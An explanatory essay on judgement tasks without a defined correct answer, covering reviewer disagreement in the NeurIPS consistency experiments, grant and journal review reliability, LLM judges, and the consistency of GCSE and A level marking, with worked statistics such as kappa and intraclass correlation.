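# Judgement tasks without a defined correct answer and the limits of automating them

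## What is a judgement task without a defined correct answer?

Much expert work consists of judging other people's work. Researchers review each other's papers, examiners mark essays and editors choose what to publish. A judge here means any person or system that gives a score, a ranking or a decision. Some judging comes with an answer key, a recorded set of correct answers that anyone can use to check the judge, but much of it does not. The lack of a key matters more now that institutions are giving parts of the work to AI systems.

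Suppose three qualified reviewers follow the same instructions and score a research paper 4, 6 and 7 out of 10. If the correct score is 6, the other two reviewers made errors, and somebody should be able to say what they missed. If there is no correct score, the three scores are informed opinions, and their average of 5.7 is a compromise between them rather than a better estimate.

In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat variation between judges as error, because people who disagree cannot all be right. A reviewer in Prospect asked what, in that case, the "signal" is. For *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed people who had submitted papers to the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They suggested that assessing a paper may be a task with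 "no objectively right answer". Their evidence was that people disagreed, including co-authors asked which of their joint papers was better. Disagreement alone cannot settle whether a right answer exists, because people also disagree about sums, which have one.

Part of the difficulty is that a score can be a recommendation rather than a measurement. When NeurIPS asks reviewers to assess proposals for its competition track, a 6 means "strong accept", a 4 "borderline accept" and a 1 "strong reject". Whether a 4 is a good recommendation may depend on how many places there are and what else people have submitted.

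### Four ways to settle an answer

Some tasks, such as multiplying 17 by 24, have one correct answer that anyone competent can work out. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, used questions of this kind. Each model had to decide whether an answer to a mathematics or multiple-choice question was correct, and a program checked the verdict against the recorded solution.

Other tasks have a correct answer, but people can learn it only later or after further testing. A radiologist who calls a shadow on a scan malignant is already right or wrong, though it may take a biopsy to show which. A forecaster who predicts rain on Saturday has to wait until then to find out. After enough of these judgements have been checked, it becomes fairly clear which radiologists and forecasters are good at their jobs.

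A rule or an authority can also determine the correct answer. In football, the laws of the game define a foul, but for the purposes of the match a foul is whatever the referee gives. The referee can still be wrong (a replay may show that there was no contact), but only because the laws define what counts as a foul. Similarly, an examination board can set the official mark for a script.

In some tasks, only qualified judgement determines the answer. For example, two sound papers might compete for the last place in a conference. One fully answers a small question, and the other opens a large question but only partly answers it. Reviewers can know everything about both papers and still choose differently.

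The main track of NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the organisers resolved boundary cases by looking for consensus between area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers, and the senior area chairs above them. *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* gives a first-hand account of recommending papers that the conference rejected after the senior chairs ranked them, and attributes the rejections to the number of submissions. The program chairs reply that space played a negligible role and that they finished comfortably below the venue's capacity. Whichever account of the motive is right, experienced people set the line between acceptance and rejection by agreement.

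Ten years of citations would not settle such a case. Citations count how often other researchers mention a paper, so a committee that wanted the more original paper need not concede even if the other was cited more.

Two questions about the same subject can differ in whether they have a correct answer. Psychologists who study groups separate "intellective" tasks, which have an objectively correct answer, from "judgment" tasks, which rest on subjective judgement. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) used that distinction in an experiment with 68 four-person groups. Its judgment tasks included predicting how a larger group of Americans would rate the quality of slogans and images. There may well be no correct answer to how good a slogan is, but a survey can find how a particular group of people will rate it. Asking the second question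 instead of the first provides an answer to score against, but it also changes the task.

### Checking and weighing in the same task

Few real tasks belong wholly to one of these kinds. For example, a reviewer may write in a single sentence that a proof has a gap, which another reader can check, and that the gap matters less than the idea, which requires weighing one against the other.

The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines contain many tasks with a defined correct answer and many without one. Reviewers must ask whether a paper's claims are properly supported and, in theoretical work, whether the proofs are sound. They must also ask whether the results are significant and original. Some instructions combine the two kinds of task, such as the one saying that reviewers should weigh a theory paper's assumptions against the novelty of its result.

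The guidelines also give an example of a paper that would fail only on originality. Its result is that a linear classifier, which divides data into two groups with a straight boundary, cannot reproduce a curved boundary. This matters a lot, and an author could prove it rigorously and explain it clearly, but readers either know it already or would not be surprised by it. A literature search could establish whether somebody has published the result before, but not how surprising a paper ought to be, which the conference has to decide.

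Suppose three reviewers score a paper 4, 6 and 7. The one who gave it a 7 missed a gap in the proof. The one who gave it a 4 found the gap and thought it fatal, while the one who gave it a 6 found it but thought the idea worth publishing anyway. The reviewer who missed the gap ought to reconsider on seeing it, but the other two may disagree without either having overlooked anything. Better checking would therefore remove only some of the spread in the scores.

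Essay marking also involves both checking and judgement. An examiner can check the dates, the quotations and whether the candidate answered the question. Deciding whether a bold argument with two factual errors deserves a higher mark than a dull one with none takes judgement, unless the mark scheme has a rule for it. Software can get the marks roughly right without doing either. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Its scores may correlate reasonably well with those of human graders, because better writers tend to use such words, but it doesn't check the essay's logic or facts.

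At NeurIPS the area chair does much of what an editor does elsewhere. In *Refining the Review Cycle*, the conference told its area chairs that their judgement in combining reviews "largely determines our program". NeurIPS reports that in 2025 some area chairs fought for papers that reviewers had doubted, and the program chairs often agreed with them. Others produced evidence of serious faults that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected papers with high ratings. Colleagues can check evidence of a fault, but an area chair who believes a paper is good enough to accept over its reviewers' doubts has to persuade others.

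### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Ground truth is a correct answer that holds independently of the judgement under test. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, illustrated it in *How to recognize AI snake oil* with two photographs of faces, which either show the same person or do not. An answer key is a record of such facts. It may contain mistakes, and some facts, such as the presence of an undetected tumour, may not be recorded anywhere.

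Accuracy, in the usual technical sense, is the share of judgements that match the key. In simplified notation, the definition in *SLMJury* is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[v_i = v_i^*\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $v_i$ is the judge's verdict on item $i$, and $v_i^*$ is the correct verdict from the key. The term in brackets counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a judge who matches the key on 80 items out of 100 has an accuracy of 0.8. Everything depends on where $v_i^*$ comes from. Put another reviewer's opinion in its place and the formula still returns a number, but the number is now a rate of agreement between two judges. Researchers have proposed other definitions of accuracy for such cases, and the definitions compete.

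Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Validity is how well a judgement captures the quality the judge set out to assess. The two are easy to confuse because consistent judges seem competent. The textbook chapter describes a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Two assistants applying this rule would choose the same team every time, but the rule would not help them pick faster runners. Low reliability also doesn't prove that judgements are baseless, since two reviewers may disagree because each has noticed a different real strength.

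A proxy is a measurable outcome that stands in for the quality of interest, as citations do for the quality of research. The same chapter describes an algorithm built to find the patients who would gain most from a special care programme. Its developers had it predict healthcare costs, apparently assuming that costs reflect need. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients who were not Black, so the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. Even with excellent cost predictions, it would have chosen the wrong patients.

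### LLM judges and degrees of delegation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large quantities of writing to produce text. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, rank or review work. Setting one up can take little more than a page of instructions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints a typical set, under which the model must act as an impartial judge, compare two assistants' answers to a user's question, and finish with a code for the better answer or for a tie. The model should consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It is often possible to check an answer's accuracy, but mostly not its creativity. Because the instructions don't specify how to weigh these factors against each other, two careful people could follow them exactly and pick different winners.

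Newer systems can look things up or run other software before reaching a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of these systems, argues that reliable judgement requires actively gathering evidence in this way, but its comparison of five such judges found uneven gains on benchmarks built around preferences. This is roughly what we would expect if extra evidence helps more with checking than with weighing, although a comparison of overall scores cannot establish the cause.

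How an institution uses a verdict matters as much as how the judge reaches it. An institution delegates least when it treats the verdict only as advice. For its 2026 conference, AAAI, an association of AI researchers, added one AI-generated review to the two human reviews each paper received in the first phase. The AI review gave no rating or recommendation, and people made every decision. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone or with the option of consulting an LLM. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers had that option.

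A system can go further and supply a score that people use to make their own decision, or, at the furthest point, make the decision itself. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* opens with examples of both. In one, a criminal risk system categorises a defendant as likely to miss a court date, and a court may consider this and still release the person. In another, an automated system locks a user out of a social media account, and the platform offers neither details nor an appeal.

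These degrees overlap. At AAAI, senior committee members read the AI review before recommending which papers should go forward, so the review could change a recommendation even though it contained no score. A score becomes a decision as soon as an institution sets a cut-off and stops looking at the cases below it.

### Why automation raises the question

Institutions have long relied on human judges without having accuracy figures for them. A journal, for example, chooses reviewers for their expertise, asks them for reasons and may allow an appeal, but it does not normally publish an error rate for each one.

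Software, by contrast, is usually judged on its accuracy. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating learning outcomes, so the supplier of an essay-marking program would need an accuracy figure, and somebody would have to decide what counts as an accurate mark. Buyers and researchers also look for accuracy. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommended using automated graders to replace or supplement nonexpert human graders in large evaluations because they cost less and had "comparable accuracy".

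Expense and volume both create pressure to automate. RAND describes expert grading as slow and expensive, and ICLR (2026), another machine-learning conference, needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers to reach 13,763 decisions, or more than four reviews per reviewer.

Narayanan separated this kind of task from others in a 2019 talk on AI snake oil, before LLM judges came into use. He sorted applications of AI into three groups. The first was perception, including face recognition and reading medical scans, where he expected continued progress because ground truth exists. The second was "automating judgment", with spam filtering, hate speech detection and essay grading as examples. He said these tools were improving but would never be perfect, because "reasonable people can disagree about the correct decision". The third was predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime,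 which he called "fundamentally dubious".

The talk is now out of date as a guide to what AI can do. *Agent-as-a-Judge* credits LLM judges with near-human quality on many open-ended tasks. Narayanan's reason for treating judgement separately has held up better because it concerns the task rather than the machine. But if reasonable people disagree about the correct decision, it is unclear what standard an imperfect program falls short of. His middle group also includes tasks that differ in how disputes can be settled. A court can rule on a disputed case of copyright detection, while an essay grade may have only the opinions of other graders to support it.

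Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor returned to the subject in *A sneak peek into the book*, using the example of content moderation. They argued that AI can learn to tell acceptable posts from unacceptable ones once people have labelled thousands of them, but that deciding what counts as acceptable takes a judgement about values. The textbook chapter applies similar reasoning to marking. A program that learns from teachers' past grades may smooth out some of their inconsistencies, but where no objective ground truth is available "there is no way to escape human judgment". If the developers test the program on more essays that teachers have graded, its accuracy figure will measure how often it matches the teachers' grades.

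## How much do expert reviewers of research disagree?

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs of the 2014 conference. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two groups at random, but split the area chairs by hand to give each side the expertise it needed. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers didn't. The conference accepted any duplicated paper that either committee wanted to accept.

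The committees disagreed on 26% of the 166 papers that completed the process. Before the results came out, Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence had guessed 20%.

By 2021 the conference was receiving more than 9,000 submissions, and many researchers complained that growth had made its decisions more random. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). This time they split the reviewers and area chairs at random separately for each duplicated paper, and no reviewer or area chair knew about the experiment. The papers' authors knew because they had to answer two sets of reviews. The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out.

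| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with a split decision | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

People argued most about the last row. If the conference had used different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different ones.

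The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 of the duplicated papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have confirmed between 38% and 62% of acceptances. The 2021 experiment had 401 acceptances across both committees, and its result was almost the same. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of split decisions of 19.2% to 32.6% in 2014 and 20.2% to 25.8% in 2021. These results show no sign that decisions became less consistent as the conference grew, although the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a modest change.

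Two committees reviewing the same paper could each be unanimous and still reach opposite decisions, as happened with 24 papers in 2021. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common.

The 580 joint rejections in 2021 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues had good reason to include these papers, since authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews. If they are excluded, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. The 50.6% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on papers that at least one committee accepted.

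Some authors also gave up on the copy of their paper with the worse scores and commented only on the other copy. This happened with 50 papers and could have made the committees look less consistent than they were. But the conference normally accepted any paper that either committee wanted, and it eventually accepted only two of these 50, so they can't account for many of the 203 splits.

### How much better than chance?

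The 2021 committees made the same decision on 77% of papers, but two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. One accepted 23.4% of the papers and the other 22.1%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 65% of the papers, with both accepting 5.2% and both rejecting 59.7%. Two committees that each accepted 5% of papers at random would agree on more than 90% of them.

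Cohen's kappa is a standard way of correcting for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of papers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by deciding at random with the same acceptance rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than a lottery. For the two experiments it comes to

$$\kappa_{2014} = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} \approx 0.33 \qquad \kappa_{2021} = \frac{0.770 - 0.649}{1 - 0.649} \approx 0.345$$

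On a scale from 0 (random selection) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between the committees was about a third in both years. Rough 95% intervals are 0.16 to 0.50 for 2014 and 0.27 to 0.42 for 2021. Leaving out the withdrawn papers lowers the 2021 value to 0.31.

Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report kappa. They compare the observed rate of split decisions, 23.0%, with the 35.1% they would expect from random decisions, and call the difference a 35% relative improvement. This is nearly the same quantity, as rearranging the formula shows:

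$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

With their figures, that is 1 − 23.0/35.1, or 0.345. Their calculation differs from kappa only in using the average acceptance rate of the two committees instead of each committee's own rate. The two rates were so close in 2021 that this makes no practical difference. For 2014 they get 31% rather than 33% because they round the acceptance rate from about 26% to 25%.

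The finding that half of the accepted papers would change is the same result in another form. Dividing the 203 split decisions by the 401 acceptances gives 50.6%. A lottery would have given 77.3%, and 1 − 50.6/77.3 is again 0.345.

### Why stricter selection makes outcomes more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for talks ("orals") or extra prominence ("spotlights"). In 2021, one set of committees recommended 29 of the duplicated papers as orals or spotlights, and the other set recommended 25. The two groups of recommendations had 3 papers in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

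The committees' raw agreement was highest here. They differed on 48 of the 882 papers, or 5.4% (the published figure is 5.8%), but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.08.

Beygelzimer and colleagues were also able to work out what would have happened at other cut-offs, because area chairs had marked some decisions as ones the conference could move up or down.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Split decisions | Acceptances the other committee rejects | Improvement on chance |
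|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 5.4% | 89% | 8% |
| All except posters marked as ones to drop if necessary | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63% | 25% |
| The actual recommendations | 22.7% | 23.0% | 51% | 35% |
| Those plus rejections marked as ones to promote if possible | 34.4% | 29.4% | 43% | 35% |

As selection gets stricter, a second review would reject a larger share of the accepted papers, partly because fewer would be accepted twice by chance. A lottery that accepts 3% of papers would pick only about 3% of its original winners if run again. The figures in the last column are corrected for this, and they still fall from 35% to 8%.

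The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, which may explain why about half of the papers accepted by one were also accepted by the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores moved together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. If the scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the papers with the best averages, a paper must score 0.75 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top 22.7%. The papers that reach it average about 1.33 standard deviations above the mean. The other committee would be expected to score those papers 1.33 × 0.586, or 0.78, standard deviations above the mean on average. That is very close to the cutoff of 0.75, so it would accept about half of them.

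To reach the top 3.1%, a paper needs a score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Papers that reach it average about 2.26 with their own committee, but their expected average with the other committee is only 1.32. By this estimate, the other committee would accept most of them without a spotlight and choose about a quarter for a spotlight again. The real committees agreed less often, with only 3 papers in common, which made up 6 of their 54 selections. That may be chance, given how few papers there were. Beygelzimer and colleagues also suggest that the choice of talks depends partly on things like appeal to a broad audience, and may be more subjective than scoring.

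Accepting more papers would not have helped much by this measure, since the improvement over chance stays at 35% when the acceptance rate rises to 34.4%. Many of the splits were close, though. Area chairs later described about half of those they commented on as borderline. The share of splits drops from 23.0% to 16.0% if decisions that differ only by a marked "could move up" or "could move down" count as agreement.

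Some researchers think kappa is too harsh. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, argues that peer review's poor reputation is partly due to the choice of statistic. It recommends alternatives, including a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet that assumes much less chance agreement when one outcome is far more common than the other. Gwet's coefficient for the NeurIPS 2021 decisions is about 0.65, nearly double the kappa.

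For orals and spotlights, however, Gwet's coefficient is about 0.94, even though the committees had almost no choices in common, because it fully counts agreement on the hundreds of papers that nobody wanted to highlight. That is reasonable if the purpose is to screen out weak papers. But the coefficient is a very poor measure of whether a second committee would choose the same winners, and kappa is a better guide to that.

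### Measuring agreement between scores

Kappa in this form works for decisions to accept or reject. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers, as opposed to differences between reviewers of the same paper:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

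Suppose three papers each go to a different pair of reviewers, and the scores are 2 and 4 for the first paper, 7 and 5 for the second, and 8 and 10 for the third. The scores in each pair differ by two points, which gives a within-paper variance of 2. The three averages are 3, 6 and 9, and their variance is 9. Disagreement between reviewers alone would produce a variance of 1 in the averages (2 divided by the two reviewers), which leaves 8 for real differences between the papers. The ICC is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8.

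Now suppose the scores are 7 and 5, 6 and 8, and 9 and 7. The reviewers still differ by two points each time, but the averages are now 6, 7 and 8, with a variance of 1. Disagreement alone would account for all of that variance, so the ICC is 0.

An intraclass correlation (ICC) depends on which papers are in the pool as well as on how the reviewers behave. If the papers are all about equally good, we should expect a low ICC even from careful reviewers.

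Averaging several reviews helps, because some of the disagreement cancels out. If $r$ is the ICC for one reviewer, the reliability of an average of $n$ reviewers is

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

An ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer becomes 0.61 for the average of three. The formula can also estimate agreement between individual reviewers from agreement between averages. Before any discussion, the average scores from the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 had a correlation of 0.575. With four reviews per paper, which Huang found was usual that year, this implies a correlation of only about 0.25 between individual reviewers. The difference matters when comparing NeurIPS with journals and funders, because studies of journals and funders mostly report agreement between single reviewers, while the NeurIPS experiments compared whole committees.

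### Journals

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 70 measurements of reviewer agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.40). In the studies that reported kappa instead, the average was 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21), which means that reviewers got 17% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Bornmann and colleagues describe this as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would produce, but the actual increase is usually smaller.

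Even these averages may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement. The researchers estimate that going from 100 manuscripts to 500 lowers the expected ICC from 0.40 to 0.34. They suspect that small studies are more likely to be published when they report high agreement. Studies that didn't describe the reviewers' rating scale also reported more agreement than studies that described it, and the researchers take this omission as a sign of poorer work. A simpler pooling method, which gives more weight to the large studies, gives an average ICC of 0.23.

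They found no significant difference in reviewer agreement between disciplines, or between journals that hide the authors' names from reviewers and journals that don't. The pooled results don't show more agreement in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, but this comparison is fairly weak because only 7 of the 44 measurements came from the natural sciences.

### Grant applications

The most pessimistic result comes from research funding. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) simulated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Researchers cannot get access to the records of real reviews, according to UW–Madison, the university behind the study. The 43 reviewers scored and critiqued applications from a set of 25.

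Pier and colleagues found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments. Reviewers also turned comments into scores differently, so two who listed a similar number of strengths and weaknesses could give quite different scores. The outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer an application went to than on the research it proposed.

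Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected to how others used this result. The estimated ICC was 0, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.14, but the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, which came from roughly the top 18% of submissions. As in the second set of scores above, the applications may have differed too little for agreement to show up.

Erosheva and colleagues analysed the scores that reviewers gave 2,076 NIH applications of all standards before any panel discussion. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. A set of 72 applications to another American body gave almost the same values, 0.37 and 0.64. When they kept only the better applications, the estimated ICC fell, reaching zero once they had dropped about the bottom third.

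That last demonstration probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers selected the better applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Selecting this way automatically narrows the range of average scores. In the study by Pier and colleagues, a separate, earlier review had selected the applications. But the main objection still holds, and their 2018 result doesn't show that reviewers are unable to tell good applications from bad ones.

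Low agreement may still be a problem for a funder, because an agency that can pay for only a fifth of its applications has to choose among the good ones, where agreement seems to be weakest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports a similar pattern. With a hypothetical cut-off for funding, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications and only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap comes from the strict cut-off, since chance agreement is much lower for the rarer outcome.

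*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.26 for a single reviewer. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. It found ICCs of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review, and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that an application typically received. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability.

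Of the four, the Foundation Dam had both the smallest disagreements and the lowest ICC, at 0.18. Its reviewers were on average 0.54 points away from the mean score for an application, on a seven-point scale. The Kavli Trust's reviewers were 1.00 point away on average, but its ICC was higher, at 0.26. Dam's ICC was lower because its scores were bunched closely together, so even small disagreements could change the order of the applications.

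Specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Perhaps the specialists noticed more to argue about, or funders sent them the hardest cases. Little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being harsher or more generous than others, since adjusting every score for its reviewer's usual strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

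*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, however, describes very high agreement between the experts who assessed proposals for a large European fellowship scheme, even before they met to discuss them. It suggests this may be partly because the proposals were generally of high quality. That would fit the Dam result, because reviewers can give strong proposals similar scores without agreeing on which is best.

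### Newer estimates

According to Huang, as of October 2026 the two NeurIPS experiments were still the only direct measurements of how a conference's decisions would change with new reviewers. More recent figures come from models of ordinary reviews, mostly from ICLR, which publishes its scores.

Huang used the final scores of papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 to estimate how much reviewers differed, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. This estimate is probably a little low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%. Reviewers can see each other's scores before they settle on their own, and the model is built as if the resulting agreement were information about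 the paper.

In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) looked instead at the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. In their model, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. They then simulated each conference twice, accepting the top 32% of papers by score each time. The second run accepted 56% of the papers accepted in the first for 2023, and 47% for 2027, which is equivalent to a fall in kappa from about 0.36 to 0.22.

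This doesn't mean that reviewers had become more careless. Between 2023 and 2025, while the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among scores for a single paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by a much larger proportion, from 0.73 to 0.49, because more papers clustered around the borderline. In 2027 the conference also moved from six possible ratings to four, and papers had about three reviews each instead of nearly four. In the simulations, these two changes did far more damage that year than the growing similarity of different papers' scores.

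The two sets of results are compatible, because Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final scores either. Discussion brings reviewers' scores closer together. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 by the end of the review process, mostly because reviewers who had given low scores raised them.

Discussion may not bring a committee closer to what another committee would say. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Carnes and Pier (2017) studied simulated NIH panels using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them.

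## How much do examiners and editors disagree?

Research on how much teachers agree when grading is older than research on peer review. In 1912, the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to high schools and asked teachers to grade them out of 100. Well over a hundred teachers replied, and their grades spanned more than 30 points for one paper and more than 40 for the other.

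A range depends only on the harshest and most generous graders, so it overstates typical disagreement. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated the exercise with ninety teachers from one school district, who had recently been trained to assess writing. Their grades for a single paper also covered more than 40 points.

In neither study did anybody have the authority to say what a paper deserved. Exam boards give somebody that authority.

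### The definitive mark

In England, most pupils take GCSE exams at about 16, and many take A levels at about 18. Four exam boards mark them, and the regulator Ofqual oversees the boards. Ofqual reports that in 2025 candidates produced more than 17 million scripts, and the boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them.

Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes the main check on examiners who mark on screen. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a mark for each. Most boards then mix these "seeds" in with the other answers, without telling examiners which they are. An examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may review that examiner's earlier marking.

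In *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2018) explain that one or more senior examiners, often including the paper's principal examiner, decide the definitive mark for a seed. Boards keep no formal record of who took part. The definitive mark counts towards the candidate's result, whatever marks other examiners give the same answer. Seeds typically make up about 5% of what an examiner marks.

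For some long answers, boards have two examiners mark the same work independently. One method is to award the higher mark, unless the two are too far apart. Another is to have a senior examiner mark second and use that examiner's mark. If the first examiner gives an essay 14 and the second gives it 12, the candidate could get 14 under the first method and 12 under the second.

### The chance of getting the definitive grade

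Rhead and colleagues analysed 16.4 million marks from the summer 2017 exams, nearly all of them for seeds, which are responses that senior examiners have already given a definitive mark. They compared examiners' marks with the definitive marks, then estimated how likely a candidate was to get the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. For whole qualifications, the chance ranged from 52% in an English language and literature qualification to 96% in a mathematics qualification. The chance of getting a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95% in every qualification.

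A small difference in marks can change a grade. Suppose a physics paper has a maximum of 75 marks, with 60 needed for a B and 68 for an A, and that one script has a definitive mark of 62. Suppose also that examiners' marks for this script follow a bell curve centred on 62, with a standard deviation of 3 marks. That is 4% of the maximum, which is about the upper end of what Rhead and colleagues found for physics papers. The chance of a mark below the B boundary is

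$$P(\text{mark below } 60) = \Phi\left(\frac{60 - 62}{3}\right) = \Phi(-0.67) \approx 0.25$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre. The candidate has about a 25% chance of a C and a 2% chance of an A, which leaves about 72% for the definitive grade, a B. (Marks are whole numbers and 60 still earns a B. Allowing for this reduces the chance of a C to about 20%.)

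If the standard deviation were 6 marks, the chance of a B would fall to 47%. If it stayed at 3 but the definitive mark were 64, in the middle of the grade, the chance of a B would be 82%. The measure therefore depends on the grade boundaries as well as the examiners, so two exam papers with equally consistent examiners can have quite different results if one has wider grades.

Combining marks from several papers makes a wrong grade less likely. With three papers like this one, the B grade would be 24 marks wide instead of 8. If the examiners' differences on each paper were independent, the standard deviation would rise only from 3 to 5.2, because harsh marks on one paper would partly cancel generous marks on another. A candidate whose definitive total was six marks above the boundary, or two marks per paper, would have a 12% chance of getting the lower grade, compared with 25% on a single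 paper.

### Short questions and long answers

Consistency varies widely between subjects. The figures below are averages for single exam papers, so they are lower than those for whole qualifications. They are calculated from thresholds that Rhead and colleagues set 0.05 below each subject's average.

| Subject | Papers in the study | Average chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|---|
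| Mathematics | 60 | 88% |
| Chemistry | 37 | 86% |
| Physics | 45 | 81% |
| Biology | 39 | 79% |
| French | 14 | 74% |
| Psychology | 15 | 64% |
| Geography | 31 | 60% |
| Economics | 19 | 58% |
| English language | 19 | 52% |
| English literature | 27 | 51% |
| History | 64 | 51% |
| Business studies | 15 | 51% |
| English language and literature | 11 | 45% |

Examiners generally agree more in subjects with many short questions than in those where candidates write at length. Rhead and colleagues explain that most mathematics questions carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer, while examiners applying a mark scheme to a more subjective question may legitimately differ. They warn against trying to make marking in every subject as consistent as in mathematics. A board could improve its consistency figures by asking for fewer long answers, but exams include them for reasons of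 validity.

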